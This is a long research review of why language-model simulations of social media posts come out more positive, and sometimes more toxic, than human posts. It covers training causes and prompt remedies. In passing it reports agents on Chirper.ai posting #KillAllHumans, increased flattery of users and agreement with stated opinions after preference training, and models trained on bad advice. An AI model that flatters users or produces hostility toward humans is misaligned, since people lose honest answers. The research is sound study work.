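Bian and colleagues also tested whether tone depends on group size, using only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They varied the number of participants from 2 to 32 and found that sentiment rose steadily in groups of more than five. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which each participant responds to already agreeable messages and makes the conversation even more agreeable.

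Conversation length could also explain why larger groups were more positive. Groups of up to five stopped after 30 messages, groups of eight after 50, and groups of 32 after 150, so conversations became longer at the same point where they became more positive. Participants in a long chat may run out of things to say and fall back on thanks and agreement, whatever the size of the group. Separating the two explanations would require varying the group size while keeping the number of messages fixed.

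Models may also populate a community with people who have less to complain about. When the models in this study invented the participants' roles, between 27% and 62% of the roles were professionals such as engineers and teachers, compared with about 10% of the world's workers. Farm workers and people in elementary jobs made up at most 6% of the roles, compared with 40% of workers. The study didn't test whether these roles affected the tone, but anyone simulating a town should probably specify the residents' roles rather than let the model choose them.

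#### Continuing real threads

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) is more recent and has a better human baseline, with comments that date from before ChatGPT. In the study, GPT-5.2 continued 120 Reddit threads about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. In one version of the simulation, the model had no persona. In another, it wrote each comment as one of 68 personas, which the researchers built by grouping real Reddit users by writing style and adding an age and gender. Each persona came with five real comments as examples of its style.

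People's comments had an average sentiment of 0.14, while the personas' comments averaged 0.22 and were less toxic. So a newer model with real writing samples was still too positive, though much less so than the disability personas. Its comments were also too similar to one another, with an average similarity of 0.54 without personas and 0.46 with them, compared with 0.23 among people's comments. A simulated thread can come fairly close to the right average tone and still lack the range of opinion that makes real threads argumentative.

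### Simulated political arguments

Personas based on real political users can have the opposite problem. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models reply to tweets about the 2024 US presidential election in the role of 1,186 real X users. These users had replied to the same tweets themselves, so the researchers could compare each model's reply with the person's.

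They tried two prompts. One gave only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 for the left to +1 for the right. The other gave the user's name, profile text and 30 past tweets instead. Google's Perspective tool then estimated how likely each reply was to be toxic.

About 5% of the real replies were toxic. The models wrote few toxic replies when given only the user's political leaning. They wrote more when given the user's past tweets, and two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, exceeded the human rate.

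For nearly all the models, a typical reply was also more toxic than most of the 30 tweets in its prompt. The two Google models' replies were often more toxic than all 30, which would happen only about 3% of the time if a model's replies were as varied as the user's own tweets. Comparing replies with the user's tweets may overstate how much the models exaggerate, because people can be angrier when they reply to a political post than when they write one. People's real replies to the tweets the models answered are a fairer standard, and by that standard the study identifies only Google's models as too toxic.

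Political views became more extreme too. When DeepSeek's large model played Republican users, the share of its replies that took the Republican side rose from about 45% when it was given only the user's leaning to 95% when it was given past tweets. When it played politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The models also overused symbols of political identity. Emojis appeared in 13% of the human tweets and hashtags in 4%, while emojis and hashtags appeared in over 49% of Mistral's. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's tweets as in people's.

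Nudo and colleagues call this generative exaggeration, meaning that the model overdoes a user's most noticeable traits. They argue that it comes from training, not from the prompt. However, their second prompt described the tweets as demonstrating the user's personality and tone, which could itself encourage the model to play up both. They did not score sentiment, so the study doesn't measure the positivity gap.

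#### A copy of Voat

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated the technology forum of Voat, a Reddit-like site that had many far-right users. They used Dolphin Mistral 24B, an "uncensored" model (one altered to refuse less), because ordinary assistants tend to be too polite to produce a realistic quarrel. They ran 30 simulations, each covering 30 days, and compared them with 30 real periods of the same length.

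The simulated forum was more toxic overall than the real one, Voat, with an average score of 0.143 compared with 0.119. The excess came entirely from the posts that opened threads, which averaged 0.116 in the simulation and 0.031 on Voat. The simulated comments were less toxic than the real ones, averaging 0.161 compared with about 0.20.

On the real forum, people typically shared technology news in a fairly neutral way, and the hostility came in the comments. The simulated users were already hostile in their opening posts. A researcher who checked only the overall average would see moderately more toxicity than on the real forum and might tone down the whole simulation, making the comments even less realistic.

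#### An Italian election

A second simulation with uncensored models became too mild. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) created 100 users who discussed immigration, civil rights, nuclear energy and a state benefit for 21 simulated days. They used two uncensored Llama models and based the users' political leanings, activity and average toxicity on Twitter data from the 2022 Italian election.

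Composta and colleagues found that the models' writing leaned towards neutrality and that toxicity varied less than in the real data. The simulations also failed to reproduce which political groups were toxic to which. Across all the settings they tested, about 98% of the correlations between simulated and real toxicity within groups, and about 97% of those between groups, were not statistically significant. However, each within-group correlation was based on only four political groups, so it had to exceed 0.95 to be significant, and even a fairly good simulation would usually fall short of that.

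Opinions also moved towards neutral, but the language models may not be the cause. The researchers also ran a standard mathematical model that uses no language and sets each person's opinion to a weighted average of their contacts' opinions and their own original one. Opinions often drifted towards neutral in that model too, so the drift could come from people influencing one another in a connected network. The drift is in stance, so it is not evidence that the posts' sentiment became more neutral.

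### Networks where every user is a model

All the users of Chirper.ai are language model agents with a memory of their own posts, and most start with a short backstory. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. In that period, 31% of the agents posted something toxic at least once. Humans were the seventh most popular topic, and the main hashtag in toxic posts about them was #KillAllHumans. Posts about humans contained less joy and slightly more anger than other posts, but also more optimism.

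The network may have been less hostile than the 31% figure suggests, because that figure is the share of agents who ever wrote a toxic post and is a poor measure of the tone of a typical post. The agents wrote about 220 posts each on average, so if every post had been equally likely to be toxic, a rate of one in 600 would have been enough for 31% of agents to have written at least one. The real rate was probably higher, because some agents posted much more than others and some wrote many toxic posts.

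#### Moltbook

Moltbook is a newer network of the same kind. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, analysed 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from January to May 2026. They used the tweet-trained classifier that labelled the election tweets, and it agreed with human labels on 84% of 300 sampled Moltbook texts. The classifier labelled 80% of the posts neutral, 12% positive and 8% negative. The comments were more emotional, with 27% labelled positive and 20% negative.

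Negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, so agents, like people, gave more attention to bad news. But most of the responses weren't negative:

| Text being answered | Negative replies (%) | Neutral replies (%) | Positive replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7 | 53.4 | 17.0 |
| Neutral | 17.4 | 55.6 | 27.0 |
| Positive | 11.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |

Ben chaabane and colleagues describe this as neutralisation, and the most common reply to a negative text was neutral. But replies also leaned positive. Neutral texts got more positive replies than negative ones, and positive texts got positive replies much more often than negative texts got negative ones. The researchers did not score human posts on the same topics, so the study doesn't show whether people would have replied differently.

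Chakraborty and colleagues found that average sentiment was 0.34 on Moltbook, compared with 0.14 for Reddit comments and 0.22 for their own personas. Moltbook was also the least toxic of the three. This may still be consistent with the finding that most posts were neutral, because a mildly friendly text can get a positive sentiment score even when a classifier labels it neutral, and because discussions had a more positive tone than posts that nobody answered. The topics on Moltbook and Reddit differ, which makes this comparison less reliable than the one between people and personas in the same threads.

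*The Moltbook Files* (2026) likewise describes the network's tone as mostly agreeable and neutral, and reports that agents interact only weakly, with little sign of lasting relationships. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that most exchanges are one-way, and notes that outsiders generally don't know which models, prompts or memory systems the agents' owners use. An agreeable post on Moltbook might come from the model's habits or from an owner who asked for an agreeable agent. The network is therefore better evidence of how deployed agents sound than of why they sound that way.

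### Why some simulations are friendly and others hostile

These studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison settles the question, but some of them varied one factor at a time.

#### The model

An uncensored model produced the excess toxicity on the simulated Voat, but two others produced the mild Italian debate, so using an uncensored model is not enough to make a simulation hostile. It isn't always necessary either, because Google's ordinary models exceeded the human rate of toxicity when given users' past tweets. The Voat and Italian simulations used only uncensored models, so they can't show how much difference the lack of censorship made.

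Models also respond differently to the same material. Google's models wrote more toxic replies than Mistral's and DeepSeek's when given the same users' tweets. In the chatrooms, the reasoning models were less positive than the others. One model's results are therefore a poor predictor of another's, even when the personas are identical.

#### What the persona says

The persona's effect is clearest in the Voat simulation, where personas gave users right-wing political views, an education level, an age, some interests and an instruction about how toxic to be. In a separate 10-day test, Tomašević and colleagues replaced these personas with neutral ones, and average toxicity fell by 47%. Much of the hostility therefore came from the personas and not just from the uncensored model. Removing only the politics had little effect.

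Simulated users told to be moderately toxic were more toxic than those told not to be, and those told "absolutely no" toxicity were the least toxic. But the instruction did not produce a realistic level of toxicity overall, as the simulated forum was more toxic than the real Voat even though 80% of its users were in the strictest group and only 5% were in the moderate one.

The disability prompts, by contrast, named a condition but did not specify the person's temperament, income or recent experiences. The model had to fill in these details, and it made them positive. Given a description such as "a person with depression", the models mostly wrote about depression instead of expressing a low mood.

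#### Real history

A user's past posts give a model evidence of tone that a label doesn't. In the election study by Nudo and colleagues, the model's replies went from mild to exaggerated when it was given 30 tweets from a partisan user. In the Reddit study by Chakraborty and colleagues, the model was still somewhat too positive when given five comments typical of a writing style. The difference could come from the number of examples or from their content, since election tweets are full of anger and slogans, unlike most comments about games or films.

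The consistency of the examples may matter too, as it may have in the six-platform studies. Thirty tweets by one angry person all have a similar tone, whereas the three tweets in each of GPT-3.5-turbo's prompts were drawn at random. None of these studies tested the effect of consistency separately.

#### Feedback between agents

Feedback can make a community friendlier or more hostile over time only if agents respond strongly to one another's tone. In the formula used earlier for rewrites, *a* is the shift and *b* is the fraction of the original tone that survives. If the formula also holds for replies and *b* is below 1, the tone of a long chain of replies settles at *a* / (1 − *b*), however it began. With negative scored as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1, the Moltbook figures in the table above give *a* of about 0.10 and *b* of about 0.23, so tone should settle near +0.13 after two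 or three replies. But replies further down the threads were 19% positive and 20% negative, an average of about −0.01, so there was no sign of tone becoming more positive.

The simulated Voat users also did not grow more hostile as they replied to one another. Comments were more toxic than opening posts, but once the researchers had allowed for that difference, comments deep in a thread were no more toxic than early ones. The simulated users had no memory of earlier conversations and saw at most three previous messages in a thread, which limited how much they could affect one another.

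Chirper.ai's agents do have a memory, and the evidence of influence is stronger there. Over time, their posts became less like their backstories, and agents who followed each other became more alike. Hashemi and Macy could predict an agent's attitude to humans from its backstory, but adding its neighbours' attitudes improved the prediction. This kind of influence could make a friendly neighbourhood friendlier and a hostile one more hostile, so the average for the whole network might not change.

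The chatrooms of Bian and colleagues fall between these cases. Each participant saw the whole conversation so far, so many agreeable messages could influence it at once, whereas the calculation for Moltbook uses only the text being answered. That could be why messages were more positive in larger chatroom groups but not at greater depth on Moltbook. Researchers can check a simulation for such a build-up by comparing the sentiment of early and late messages, then running it again with each participant seeing only the last message or two. If late messages are no longer more positive than early ones, the participants were probably influencing one another. If they still are, the cause is more likely to be the model's habits, the personas or the way conversations wind down.

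## Why models lean positive

The usual explanation for the positivity gap is that developers train assistants on ratings of their answers, and pleasant answers get higher ratings. The text a model learns from may also lean positive already, and training against harmful output may remove ordinary anger along with abuse. The assistant's friendly manner may carry over when it writes as someone else, and a vague prompt leaves the mood up to the model. Several of these causes could affect the same post. Researchers have tested some of them in experiments, but mostly on film reviews, puzzles and chat rather than social media posts.

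### Positive language in the training text

If people write more about good things than bad ones, a base model trained on their text should too. Common words do tend to be positive, and published text also overrepresents people with comfortable lives. Bian and colleagues, who ran the chatroom simulations, counted mentions of occupations in Google Books. Professionals made up 52% of the mentions, about five times their share of the world's workers, while farm workers and people in elementary jobs made up under 2%. This could explain why models invent so many engineers and teachers, but it doesn't show that people in these jobs write more cheerful posts.

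Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found a more direct sign of a positive lean by asking models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. People in a similar experiment had rated gains and losses about equally strongly, but eight of the nine instruction-tuned models rated gains more strongly. The one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, did too, with average ratings of about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. A base model has had no preference training, so its lean probably came from its training text.

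Marks and Vollberg call the base model's result preliminary because they tested it with an earlier version of the prompts and the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test. The lean also depended on context. When two of the instruction-tuned models rated all the sums in a single list, the extra weight on gains disappeared in one and reversed slightly in the other. If sentiment in posts works the same way, example posts should weaken a lean that comes from the training text. But the election tweets had a gap even with examples in the prompt, which suggests that something else contributed.

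Positive training text also may not explain the gap, because a base model is trained to predict all text accurately, including angry text. Given a prompt that is clearly a list of election tweets, it should produce complaints about as often as people do, however cheerful the rest of the web is. Scoring a base model's posts would test this. If they were as positive as people's posts on the same topic, the training text alone could not be causing the gap. So far, the evidence that it does is only correlational.

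### Preference data that favours pleasant answers

Bian and colleagues also looked for a positive lean in two collections of preference data. PRISM contains people's ratings of models' answers from 0 to 100, and UltraFeedback contains an AI model's ratings from 0 to 10. The team counted answers rated above the midpoint as preferred and those below it as dispreferred, then scored both groups with VADER.

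| Dataset | Preferred answers | Dispreferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 97,108 | 39,634 |
| UltraFeedback | 387,224 | 124,504 |

The preferred answers were more positive on average in both collections, and the difference was larger in PRISM. Bian and colleagues suggest that training on such data makes models too positive, but say their evidence for this mechanism is correlational.

They show the size of the differences only in a chart and state in the text that both were statistically significant. With this many answers, even a very small difference can be significant. If VADER scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, a difference of 0.01 on the scale from −1 to +1 would pass their threshold in PRISM.

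Something other than tone could have produced the difference. The analysis pools answers to different questions, and cheerful questions may be easier to answer well. Length could matter too, because it affects VADER scores and raters may like longer answers for their detail. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A better test would compare similarly long answers to the same question. If the preferred answers were no more positive, the explanation based on tone would lose most of its support.

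#### What reward models score highly

Many developers first train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict ratings, and then train the assistant to get high scores from it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten public reward models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

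The reward models gave higher scores to positive words when asked for the best thing ever, and to negative words when asked for the worst. The scores therefore depended on whether a word suited the question, not on whether it was cheerful. This suggests that training with a reward model need not discourage an angry post if the user has clearly asked for one.

When asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, but when asked for the worst thing, only five distinguished more sharply among negative words. Christian and colleagues suggest that developers may cause this imbalance by asking raters which answer is better and never which is worse.

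Preference training and the original training text are also not fully separate causes, because developers usually build reward models from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared Llama and Gemma models on a question about the greatest thing ever. The most distinctive answer was "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. Training text may therefore influence the assistant's tone a second time, through the reward model's scores.

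### How a small preference becomes a large gap

Preference training usually aims for a high reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give the ideal solution to this trade-off:

new probability of a text = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

Here exp is the exponential function, β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β lets the reward change the model more.

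Suppose 32% of a model's posts are positive at the start, and positive posts earn an extra reward equal to β. The formula multiplies the weight of each positive post by exp(1), or about 2.72. The positive posts then have a total weight of 0.32 × 2.72 = 0.87 and the others still have 0.68, so the positive share rises to 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.68), or 56%.

An extra reward of β can reflect a very weak preference. In the standard model of ratings, raters choose an answer whose reward is higher by *d* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)). If β were 0.1, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried, the positive share would rise from 32% to 56% if raters chose the more positive of two otherwise equal posts only 52.5% of the time. At a β of 1, they would have to choose it 73% of the time for the same rise.

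This is only an illustration, because the extra reward is assumed and real training may stop well short of the ideal solution. Still, the formula helps explain why the gap differs between platforms. The table compares what GPT-3.5-turbo wrote with the result of applying the same extra reward to four of the human collections from 2024.

| Platform | Human posts (% positive) | With an extra reward of β (% positive) | GPT-3.5-turbo's posts (% positive) |
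|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 10 | 23 | 20.6 |
| Twitter | 32.2 | 56 | 57.0 |
| TikTok | 53.9 | 76 | 79.5 |
| YouTube | 58 | 79 | 92 |

The same reward produces a gap of 13 points on Reddit and 24 on Twitter, so the small gap on Reddit doesn't necessarily mean the model leaned less positive there. The formula is within 4 points of the model's share on three platforms but 13 points too low on YouTube. Dropping the links from the YouTube descriptions may have made them more positive, independently of the reward.

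The match does not show that preference training caused the gap. Anything that multiplied the odds of a positive post by about 2.7 would fit equally well. The calculation also uses the share of human posts that are positive in place of GPT-3.5-turbo's share before preference training, which is unknown.

#### When sentiment is the reward

Rafailov and colleagues ran an experiment that deliberately favored positive text. They trained GPT-2-large, a small and now very old model, on IMDb film reviews, then had it complete the openings of reviews. They paired the completions and used a sentiment classifier to mark the more positive one in each pair as preferred.

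They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without a separate reward model. Of the training methods they compared, DPO achieved the highest sentiment score at any given distance from the starting model.

This is causal evidence that training on a preference for positive text makes a model's writing more positive. It doesn't show that ordinary ratings contain such a preference, because the researchers added this one themselves.

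Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used an even simpler reward for film reviews. They added up the VADER values of the words in a review, divided the sum by 5 and limited the result to between -10 and 10. With such a reward, a model can score higher by repeating "great". Without the limit, training tended to collapse. In a separate task, they used DPO with the more toxic of two answers marked as preferred. DPO can therefore shift a model's tone in either direction, depending on which answers are preferred.

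### Training against harmful output

Developers also train assistants to avoid insults, threats and dangerous advice. Like abusive posts, angry but harmless ones contain swearing and blame, so a model that learns to avoid abuse may also write fewer ordinary complaints.

Christian and colleagues found signs of this kind of overreach in reward models. One small model gave its lowest scores to slurs, swear words and words about violence. It also scored some words for minority groups very low, which the team thinks happened because these words often appear in answers that raters reject. Angry complaints might score low for the same reason, although the team did not test them. A second reward model from the same developer instead gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of computer code.

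The reward formula lets us check this cause against the results for posts. Suppose that training lowers the reward for every negative post by β and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The election tweets, which were 32% positive, 21% neutral and 47% negative, would become 46% positive, 30% neutral and 24% negative. The positive share would rise by about 14 points even though training added no reward for positive posts.

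But a penalty on negative posts would also raise the neutral share, and the models in the six-platform studies generally wrote fewer neutral posts than people did. The penalty cannot produce this pattern by itself, so training against harm is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap in posts that models write from examples. Such training fits the polishing experiments better, where Llama removed the insults from hostile comments but often left the gloomy content.

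The evidence for this cause is indirect, and the simulations with uncensored models gave mixed results. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same examples of helpful answers, add harmlessness examples for only one copy, and compare how often each writes angry but inoffensive posts. Finding no difference would be strong evidence against this explanation.

### The assistant's manner in other people's voices

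An assistant has to be polite to its user, but in principle a model could learn this and still write convincingly as a rude character in a simulated forum. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) tested whether an assistant's preferences apply only to the assistant's own words.

In the test, a user explains that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks they request, one harmless and one harmful. The text stops just before the user reports the result, and the model has to predict the next word. Since the coin is fair, heads and tails should be equally likely. Nguyen combined ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and varied the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, which gave 400 versions.

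The instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B gave an average probability of about 83% to the side that led to the harmless task, and Llama 3.1 8B gave it about 54%. Base models stayed close to 50%. The effect generally grew with model size, although one small Gemma model leaned slightly the other way.

This happened even though the second stage of training normally trains the model to predict only the assistant's words. Nguyen also tested versions of the models that other researchers had trained further on narrow sets of bad advice. This training changed how the assistant behaved, but the users' messages in the examples were ordinary and harmless. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on bad advice about extreme sports or risky finance reduced the probability of the harmless side to about 43% and 42%, respectively. In the larger Qwen models, the preference weakened but did not reverse.

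This is causal evidence that changing the assistant's behaviour can change what the model predicts for another speaker. But the preference concerned harmful tasks, and a cheerful manner might not carry over in the same way. It may carry over more easily than the preference did in the coin test, because when a user requests a post in someone's voice, the model writes it as part of the assistant's own answer.

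In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found a possible route for this carry-over. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and identified a pattern of activity inside the model for each emotion. The same patterns were active whether an emotion belonged to the user, the assistant or a fictional character. Strengthening the patterns for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the assistant flatter users more, and weakening them made it harsher. If training changes how strongly such shared patterns respond, it could change the tone of every voice the model writes in.

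The assistant's cheerful manner doesn't always carry over when a model imitates other people. Google's models were more toxic than the real users whose tweets they imitated. To test whether the manner makes posts more positive, researchers could train an assistant to be gloomier and then ask it to write posts as other people. If those posts stayed as cheerful as before, the assistant's manner would not be the cause.

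### Prompts that leave the tone open

A request for "a tweet about the midterms" doesn't specify whether the writer is pleased or furious, so the tone depends on whatever lean the model already has. The request may also suggest a cheerful purpose. People who ask an assistant for a social media post often want to publish it, so the model may write the kind of polished announcement a company would post.

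Of the causes, the prompt has the most direct evidence from posts themselves, because researchers can change it, keep the model fixed and compare the output. In such comparisons, naming Reddit in the prompt made GPT-3.5-turbo's Reddit posts less positive, and neutral personas made the simulated Voat less toxic.

The election tweets had a gap even when the model was given examples to imitate, so prompts that leave the tone open can't be the whole explanation. Models also don't always express the emotion a prompt asks for. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies* measured this by using a classifier to check whether generated texts expressed the requested emotion.

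*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026) reports that several kinds of prompt scored only between 0.53 and 0.73 in that test. If a prompt specified the mood of every post and the positivity gap stayed the same, the openness of prompts would not be a cause of the gap.

### The same models before and after training

The clearest way to find when a positive lean appears in training is to test one model after each stage. Most developers release only the finished model, but the OLMo family of open models includes the intermediate versions. The base model is first trained on examples of good answers, then with DPO on preference data, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

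In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, Nguyen found almost no preference for the harmless side of the coin in the base model or after the training on good answers, but the preference jumped at the DPO stage. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found a similar jump at the same stage, from 19 to 42 points, in how far the model agreed with an opinion the user had stated.

Think, a parallel version of OLMo that learns to reason at length before answering, also went through DPO but never developed the coin preference. Its preference data contrasted strong reasoning with weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct data ranked chat answers. The content of the preference data therefore seems to matter more than the training method, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

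Bian and colleagues suggest that reasoning models wrote less positive messages in the chatrooms because working through a problem makes a model less likely to try to please. But the difference may instead come from training, if reasoning models learned from preference data that had less to do with pleasantness. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

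Neither OLMo result measures sentiment. A model that agrees with a complaint may well write a negative reply.

#### Training can also make a model gloomier

Studies that come closer to measuring sentiment show that training doesn't always make models more cheerful. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They gave each model the start of an answer to continue, and another model scored the frustration in the continuation from 0 to 10.

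The base models were fairly similar. When the start of the answer was neutral, the base version of Gemma continued with strong frustration 2% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 6% of the time. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. Instruction tuning thus made Gemma more negative and the other two less negative.

Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma with DPO on 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, with the calm answer in each pair preferred to the frustrated one. In tests where a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the change carried over to other kinds of question. This is strong causal evidence that a small amount of preference data can change a model's emotional tone well beyond the material it covers. However, the study measured the assistant's own tone, not the tone of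 posts it writes in other people's voices.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion patterns in the base and finished versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before the assistant's answer, and found a shift away from cheerfulness. In the finished version, the patterns for "brooding", "gloomy" and "sad" were stronger, and those for "enthusiastic", "playful" and "spiteful" were weaker. The shift was similar for neutral and emotional questions. When a user called the assistant basically perfect, the base version gave a flattered reply, while the finished version said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

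This result is evidence against the idea that training always makes assistants more positive. Sofroniew and colleagues think it may reflect training against both flattery and hostility. Claude's posts could still be more positive than people's, since the team measured activity inside the model before an assistant's answer and did not score posts.

Preference training can also make text more neutral. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) compared a model's summaries before and after preference training. The variance of the summaries' sentiment fell by 42% with reinforcement learning and by 34% with DPO. Since both methods had this effect, it is probably not specific to either one. However, summaries need a more even tone than posts, so raters may have preferred neutral ones.

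#### A test on posts

Researchers could test where the positivity gap arises by giving each published OLMo version the same example tweets, having it write 1,000 new ones, and comparing their sentiment with that of held-out human tweets. A gap in the base model would suggest that it comes from the training text. If the gap first appeared after the training on good answers, that would suggest it comes from the assistant's manner in those answers. If it first appeared at DPO in Instruct but not in Think, that would suggest it comes from preferences about chat. Repeating the test with prompts that specify the mood would show how much of the gap depends on leaving the mood unspecified.

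## Changing the prompt to reduce the gap

When a prompt doesn't specify a tone, the model tends to write positively, so the obvious remedy is to put more into the prompt. Stating the tone takes the least work, describing the writer takes more, and collecting the writer's posts or searching them for ones on the same subject takes the most. Descriptions of the writer seem to help least, even though they take more work than stating the tone.

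### Asking for a tone

Models respond to requests for a particular emotion. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Sahler and Jentzsch first asked GPT-3.5-turbo 80 questions without mentioning emotion. A classifier labelled 55 of the answers neutral, 23 joyful, one angry and one fearful. They then had the model answer every question in each of six emotions, including anger, disgust, fear and sadness. With a plain instruction such as "Answer the following question expressing disgust", the match between the classifier's labels and the requested emotions scored 0.74 out of 1. When they also told the model to explain how its answer expressed the emotion, the highest score was 0.53.

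Getting the right strength of feeling is harder. In a small experiment in *SENSESHIFT* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was asked for negative, neutral and positive story endings, with and without the word "very" in the request. The endings' VADER scores leaned positive even when the request was for a negative ending, and were rarely near either extreme. Adding "very" made little difference. VADER can miss a sad ending told in mild words, so the scores may exaggerate the problem.

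Peer reviews of scientific papers show a similar imbalance. In *Gen-Review* (2025), a model told to write negative reviews rejected every paper, but mostly with a score of 4, which means "Ok, but not good enough". When told to be positive, it almost always gave an 8 or a 9, and a 9 places a paper in the top 15% of those accepted. If posts follow the same pattern, asking for negative ones will produce many disappointed posts but very few furious ones.

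A number might control the intensity of a post better than an adjective. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) tried several ways of telling GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini how strongly a simulated user supported something, and a value from 0 to 100 gave the most stable results. However, the number represented the user's opinion, and the model was instructed to match its tone to it. People's tone often doesn't match their opinion, so a prompt for realistic posts should specify the two separately.

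### Asking for honesty

Asking for an "honest" or "realistic" post would be even simpler, since nobody would have to choose a tone. No published study seems to have measured how this affects the positivity gap, but a similar request has been tested on surveys. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models answer ten questions from a 2020 survey of American voters in the role of 5,441 invented respondents. Each respondent had a race, age, party and five other characteristics. Models playing such roles tend to choose socially approved answers more often than real people do, a tendency called social desirability bias.

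The researchers tried four ways of reducing it and compared the spread of answers with that of the real respondents. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions and 1 when they have no answer in common. These are the averages for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0, leaving out one prompt design that suited only six of the questions:

| Prompt | Distance from people's answers |
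|---|---|
| Original question | 0.103 |
| Neutral wording, asking what "this respondent" would think | 0.079 |
| Instruction to value logic and evidence | 0.143 |
| Request for sincerity, with a promise not to judge | 0.148 |

Asking for sincerity made the answers less realistic. Chapala and colleagues suspect that the request makes the model treat the question as a test and give safer answers, but they did not check this. The design left out of the table reversed the meaning of each question and had mixed results.

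The neutral third-person wording brought the answers closer to people's on nine of the ten questions for Llama 3.1 8B and on six for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama 3.1 70B, it produced a significant improvement on only two. That model already chose the most and least approved answers too often, while people more often chose the middle one. On some questions, the new wording shifted its answers further towards disapproved ones, and so further from people's.

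Survey answers are choices from a list, and they measure opinion, not tone. Still, the better wording is easy to try. Someone generating posts could ask the model what a given person would post about the budget, and leave out any appeal to be honest.

### The prompt's own tone

The tone of a prompt can affect the tone of the text a model writes. For *Prompt Sentiment*, Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of 500 prompts and gave them to five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The prompt's tone carried over most strongly in creative writing and in content such as blog posts, where the models sometimes exaggerated it. In chatbot conversations, the models tended to soften strong feelings, especially negative ones. They stayed fairly neutral in legal, financial and technical texts.

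The evidence is limited, because Gandhi and Gandhi show the strength of the carry-over only in a chart, the models are old, and none of the tasks involved writing a social media post. Their prompts also differed in more than tone. Unlike "Discuss economic policies in 2024", the prompt "Why are 2024 policies failing?" presupposes that the policies are failing, so a gloomier answer is partly due to the change in the question's content.

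The tone of a prompt also affects the length and accuracy of the answer. Essays and blog-style answers to negative prompts were 17.6% shorter than answers to neutral ones, and answers to positive prompts were 8.1% longer. These differences in length can distort a VADER score. Factual accuracy fell from 92.3% with neutral prompts to 84.5% with negative ones. It therefore seems safest to write the instructions in plain language, without words like "engaging" or "exciting", and to state the tone and length of the post explicitly.

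### Asking for a mix of tones

The generated posts should have the same mix of tones as the human posts, but a prompt that only specifies "a variety" leaves the proportions to the model. A tone quota sets them through the prompts. For example, if 47% of the human posts are negative, 47% of the prompts specify a negative post.

The closest test is by Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*. They collected over a million comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos from 2018 and 2019 and sorted each video's comments into groups, typically eight or nine. They grouped longer comments by topic and short ones by features such as sentiment, emotion, humour and sarcasm. GPT-5 then wrote a description of each group. For one film trailer, the largest group was "Enthusiastic Fan Reactions", with 65% of the comments. Other models wrote comments to fit each description, in proportion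 to that group's share of the human comments.

Using the groups in the prompts made the generated comments much more like people's in subject matter, but hardly more like them in tone. The average distance from people's comments in tone and style was 0.07 with one model per video and 0.05 with several, whether or not the prompts used the groups. This distance is a Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over sentiment, emotion, sarcasm, formality and other features, so a change in sentiment alone might not show up in the average.

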